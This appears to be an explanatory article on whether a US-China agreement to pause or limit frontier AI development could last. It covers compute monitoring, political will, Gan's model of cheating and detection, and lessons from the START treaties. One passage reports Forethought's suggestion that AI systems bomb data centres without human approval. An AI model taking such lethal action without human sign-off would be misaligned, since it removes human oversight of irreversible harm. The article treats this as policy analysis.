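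Each government can also find out where its own chips are. Kokotajlo argues that a deal depends less on Washington knowing where China's chips are than on Beijing knowing. If Beijing can't account for smuggled chips, it can't prove that it has no secret project, even if it is telling the truth. He thinks Washington should either enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

None of this requires much political will. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Many of the tools would also help a government regulate its own companies, so the spending would be useful even if no deal followed.

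Inspectors would be useful until the missing technology is ready. Choussat and Khoja worry that people will treat its absence as a reason to wait for years, and they expect a slowdown checked by inspectors to give the two countries time to develop better methods. Preparation would matter most after a disaster. In the example, if inspections took one month to set up instead of four, the public would reward inspected limits too, and their value would rise from −8 to 32. That is slightly more than the value of the two-month stop, and the limits would not end after two months.

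Kokotajlo would go further and write the requirements into the rules for new data centres, so that within a few years most data centres would comply without any disruption. If Congress did this in 2027, after a disaster in 2030 the United States could stop large training runs within weeks while hospitals and businesses kept using the AI they already had. China would need similar rules before a joint stop could work the same way.

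## How long the political will would last

Governments could begin a joint stop within weeks of a disaster, but Plan A needs about ten years of restraint. A government needs political will to sign an agreement and to stay in it every year afterward. Leaders get credit as soon as they sign, before making most of the sacrifices. Later, investors complain and foreign inspectors are in the laboratories, while nobody sees the catastrophe that the agreement prevented.

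A government might also sign without meaning to comply. The AI Futures Project argues that secret projects would not be worth the effort, because in its scenario they have less than a 10 percent chance of winning. A reader of its blog replied that Beijing could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project never won, because the deal would slow the United States. Such a government would probably stay in the deal as long as the limits slowed its rival more than itself.

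### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how American public attention to a problem rises and falls in five stages. At first only experts worry. Then an event alarms the public, and people demand a solution and expect it to be easy. In the third stage they learn how much a solution would cost and who would pay. Many then get discouraged or bored, and attention declines. Finally another problem replaces the first in public attention, though the agencies that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

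If the two countries signed a slowdown in the second stage, the third would begin within months, as builders lost contracts and investors lost money. More encouragingly, an agency can outlast public interest if its inspectors have a budget and legal powers. But AI companies would stay interested, and they would face less opposition once the public had stopped paying attention.

Inattention protects a limit that continues until somebody repeals it. If the limit lapses unless governments renew it, inattention can end it.

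### New leaders, better times and quiet years

An agreement that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 30 percent chance of producing a president who would leave, the United States would have about a 50 percent chance of staying throughout. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and rejoined once, as the presidency changed hands. Friedman therefore wants domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. A president who disliked such a law could still enforce it weakly.

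If anger over mass layoffs led to a slowdown in AI development, an economic recovery would remove much of that anger. A recession could weaken support for the slowdown just as much, because the government would want the growth and construction jobs that AI brings.

A successful slowdown could also lose support. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger. Several years without an AI disaster would look the same whether the slowdown had prevented one or there had never been much danger. Opponents could use those years to persuade people that the slowdown was unnecessary, even though they would be poor evidence for that claim.

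### Which trigger lasts longest

Fear after a disaster is intense but tends to fade, and what governments do while it lasts can greatly affect later policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany wrote closing dates for its reactors into law. It shut the last three in 2023, when polls showed that most Germans opposed closing them. Japan, where the accident happened, required reactors to meet new safety rules before restarting, and began restarting them within a few years.

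Anger over unemployment could last much longer than support for slowing development. A slowdown would not give the unemployed their jobs back, so after a year or two they might well decide that it had failed and demand taxes or limits on deployment instead.

A belief among security officials that alignment is hard could last longest, since it does not depend on public attention. Officials can write it into doctrine and pass it on to their successors. New research could overturn it, though, and a slowdown is partly meant to give researchers time for that work. If they had solved alignment, ending the slowdown would be the right response. The danger is that someone announces a solution prematurely, and companies waiting to resume training would be eager to believe it. The belief also depends on relatively few officials, and a new president can replace many of them.

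### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Even if political will lasted, growing compute could make it insufficient. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, and copying initially accounts for 81 percent of its progress.

If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. It closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own, slower research, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. If research speeds are constant, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader halts. When u is 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the original lead.

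Suppose both countries pause but keep building data centres, so that compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed development would close it. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. The leader would have to discover the violation and respond within that time.

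In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each government, before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the rival does not respond in time. A government caught cheating ends up in the race, so a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it.

As the time needed for a secret advance shrinks, maintaining a 32 percent chance of discovering it takes more intensive monitoring. Neither government will accept a monitoring burden above 1.5, because that is all it gains from avoiding a race. Monitoring at that limit discovers a violation after 18 months on average, which gives a 32 percent chance of discovery within 6.9 months. From month 18.9 of the pause, a secret advance would take less than 6.9 months, and voluntary cooperation is no longer sustainable.

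| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |

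Joint safety research makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, the limit at month 31.8 comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. If a follower began cheating after month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

### How far to trust the dates

These inputs are illustrative. Gan takes several from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. He chose the values that governments place on survival and control, and says they are not based on evidence.

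When Gan varies the inputs one at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring change the date most. His cost of monitoring covers the resources used but leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn. If governments gave the loss of those secrets as much weight as the resources, the total would double and no agreement could begin. However, a freeze on new compute would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

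The result also depends on what a cheating country could gain. Gan assumes that overtaking the leader is valuable in itself, even if the lead is temporary. In his example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If being first to build that AI were all that mattered, the follower would have no reason to cheat.

Gan assumes that both governments always put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent if both race and 10 percent if both hold back. The last column below extends his model to show how high the estimate for racing would have to be for both to stay in the agreement, if nothing else changes.

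| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance would take | Risk from a race needed to keep both in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 27% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 30% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 34% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 39% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 45% |

The risk that both governments must perceive to sustain the agreement rises from 27 to 45 percent in two years, while Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests that the risk they actually perceive would fall. If both lowered their estimate from 40 to 30 percent after a quiet first year, they would no longer consider the necessary monitoring worthwhile.

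Too much fear of a race can also undermine an agreement. If a government puts the risk from a race above about 53 percent, it would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Gan finds this effect when he sets the risk at 80 percent in his simulations. An agreement is then sustainable only between month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and month 10.4.

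### The odds that a deal happens and survives

The people who wrote Plan A do not expect governments to adopt it. They put the chance of Plan A or a similar deal at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A itself 3 to 15 percent. In an August Lawfare interview, the host said Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent after the Hugging Face breach, and Kokotajlo did not dispute it.

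Friedman, a critic of the plan, also reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant. Combined with the estimates of adoption, this implies a chance of roughly 2 to 10 percent that governments make such a deal and that it remains in force without serious impairment a decade later. The exact numbers mean little because they are judgements about something that has never happened. Still, the pessimism is more telling because it comes from people who want the plan to succeed.

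A coordinated slowdown could collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a war over Taiwan could lead both countries to stop publishing their research. Each would then suspect the other of racing, and would probably start racing itself.

### A collapse after years of building

Kokotajlo thinks a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than if governments had never made one, because researchers would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* disputes this. Under Plan A, the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033.

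Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate, a threefold acceleration for each tenfold increase. That would leave about six weeks, which is still very little time to negotiate a new agreement.

Plan A's safeguard is that each country can destroy the other's new data centres. Forethought doubts that either government would do this. If Beijing destroyed American data centres in response to a violation, it would lose its own in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild. A government that no longer feared misaligned AI would probably race instead. Punishing a violation, perhaps after years of calm, would therefore take as much political will as signing the agreement had.

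Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the need for political will at the critical moment, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. It would also contradict the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November on human involvement in military decisions.

### How the START treaties ended

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, it had a 15-year term and could be extended for five years at a time. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, but the treaty took effect in 1994 and lasted its full term.

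The START I nuclear arms treaty expired in December 2009 before a replacement was ready, and inspections stopped until April 2011. START II never took effect. The American and Russian presidents signed it in 1993, but Russia abandoned it in 2002, the day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both governments had enough political will to sign START II but not enough to bring it into force.

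New START followed in 2011, with a ten-year term and one possible extension. President Biden agreed to the extension in February 2021, two weeks after taking office and two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Two years later, after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of non-compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026.

START and New START show that hostile states can limit their most important weapons for decades, through several changes of leader. But those limits were easier to sustain than a pause in AI development would be, because each side kept enough weapons to retaliate and a cheater would have needed a long time to build enough missiles to matter. Under an AI pause, the warning time could shrink, and in Gan's example it halves in two years.

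### Agreeing in advance how limits would end

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines the exit clauses of START and seven other agreements. The clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave early, and none specifies what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. Limits on AI are different because many of their supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

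Finke proposes limits on training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The member states would have to approve the conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a large AI data centre.

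Each possible condition for relaxing the limits has a weakness:

- **A fixed date** is easy to check, but companies can prepare to race as soon as it arrives.
- **A period without AI incidents** says little about the more powerful systems that would follow, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.
- **Approval by an expert council** might measure safety better, but governments would have to give up some control over the decision.
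- **A joint global AI project** would let companies stop competing, but any country whose participation was essential could prevent the limits from ending.

Plan A largely leaves open how long the political will would last. It has no procedure for settling disputes, as the critique of *AI 2040* points out, so the two governments could argue indefinitely over whether to end the pause.

An agreed right to leave early can make a government more willing to join a slowdown. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the danger is real. It would gain 20 units from the slowdown if the danger is real, and lose 60 over the full term if the danger is small. On average it would lose 4, so it would refuse to sign. If it could leave after a fifth of the term on learning that the danger was small, it would lose only 12 instead of 60. Its average gain would then be about 10, so it would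 sign.

However, if the rival can also leave at short notice, a government has less reason to trust that the rival will keep holding back. Requiring both governments to approve an exit would preserve more confidence, but a worried government might feel trapped. Gan suggests other ways to make a long agreement sustainable, such as requiring faster detection each year or scheduling an earlier restart.

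Finke's five-year term extends well beyond any of the dates in Gan's example, though Gan models a complete pause and Finke only a limit on compute. A shorter first term might be easier to sustain, but the two governments would have to renew it more often. Under Finke's rules, a president who wanted the limits to end after five years could let them expire by refusing to renew them. New START ended in much the same way in February 2026, when it expired without either country having to withdraw.
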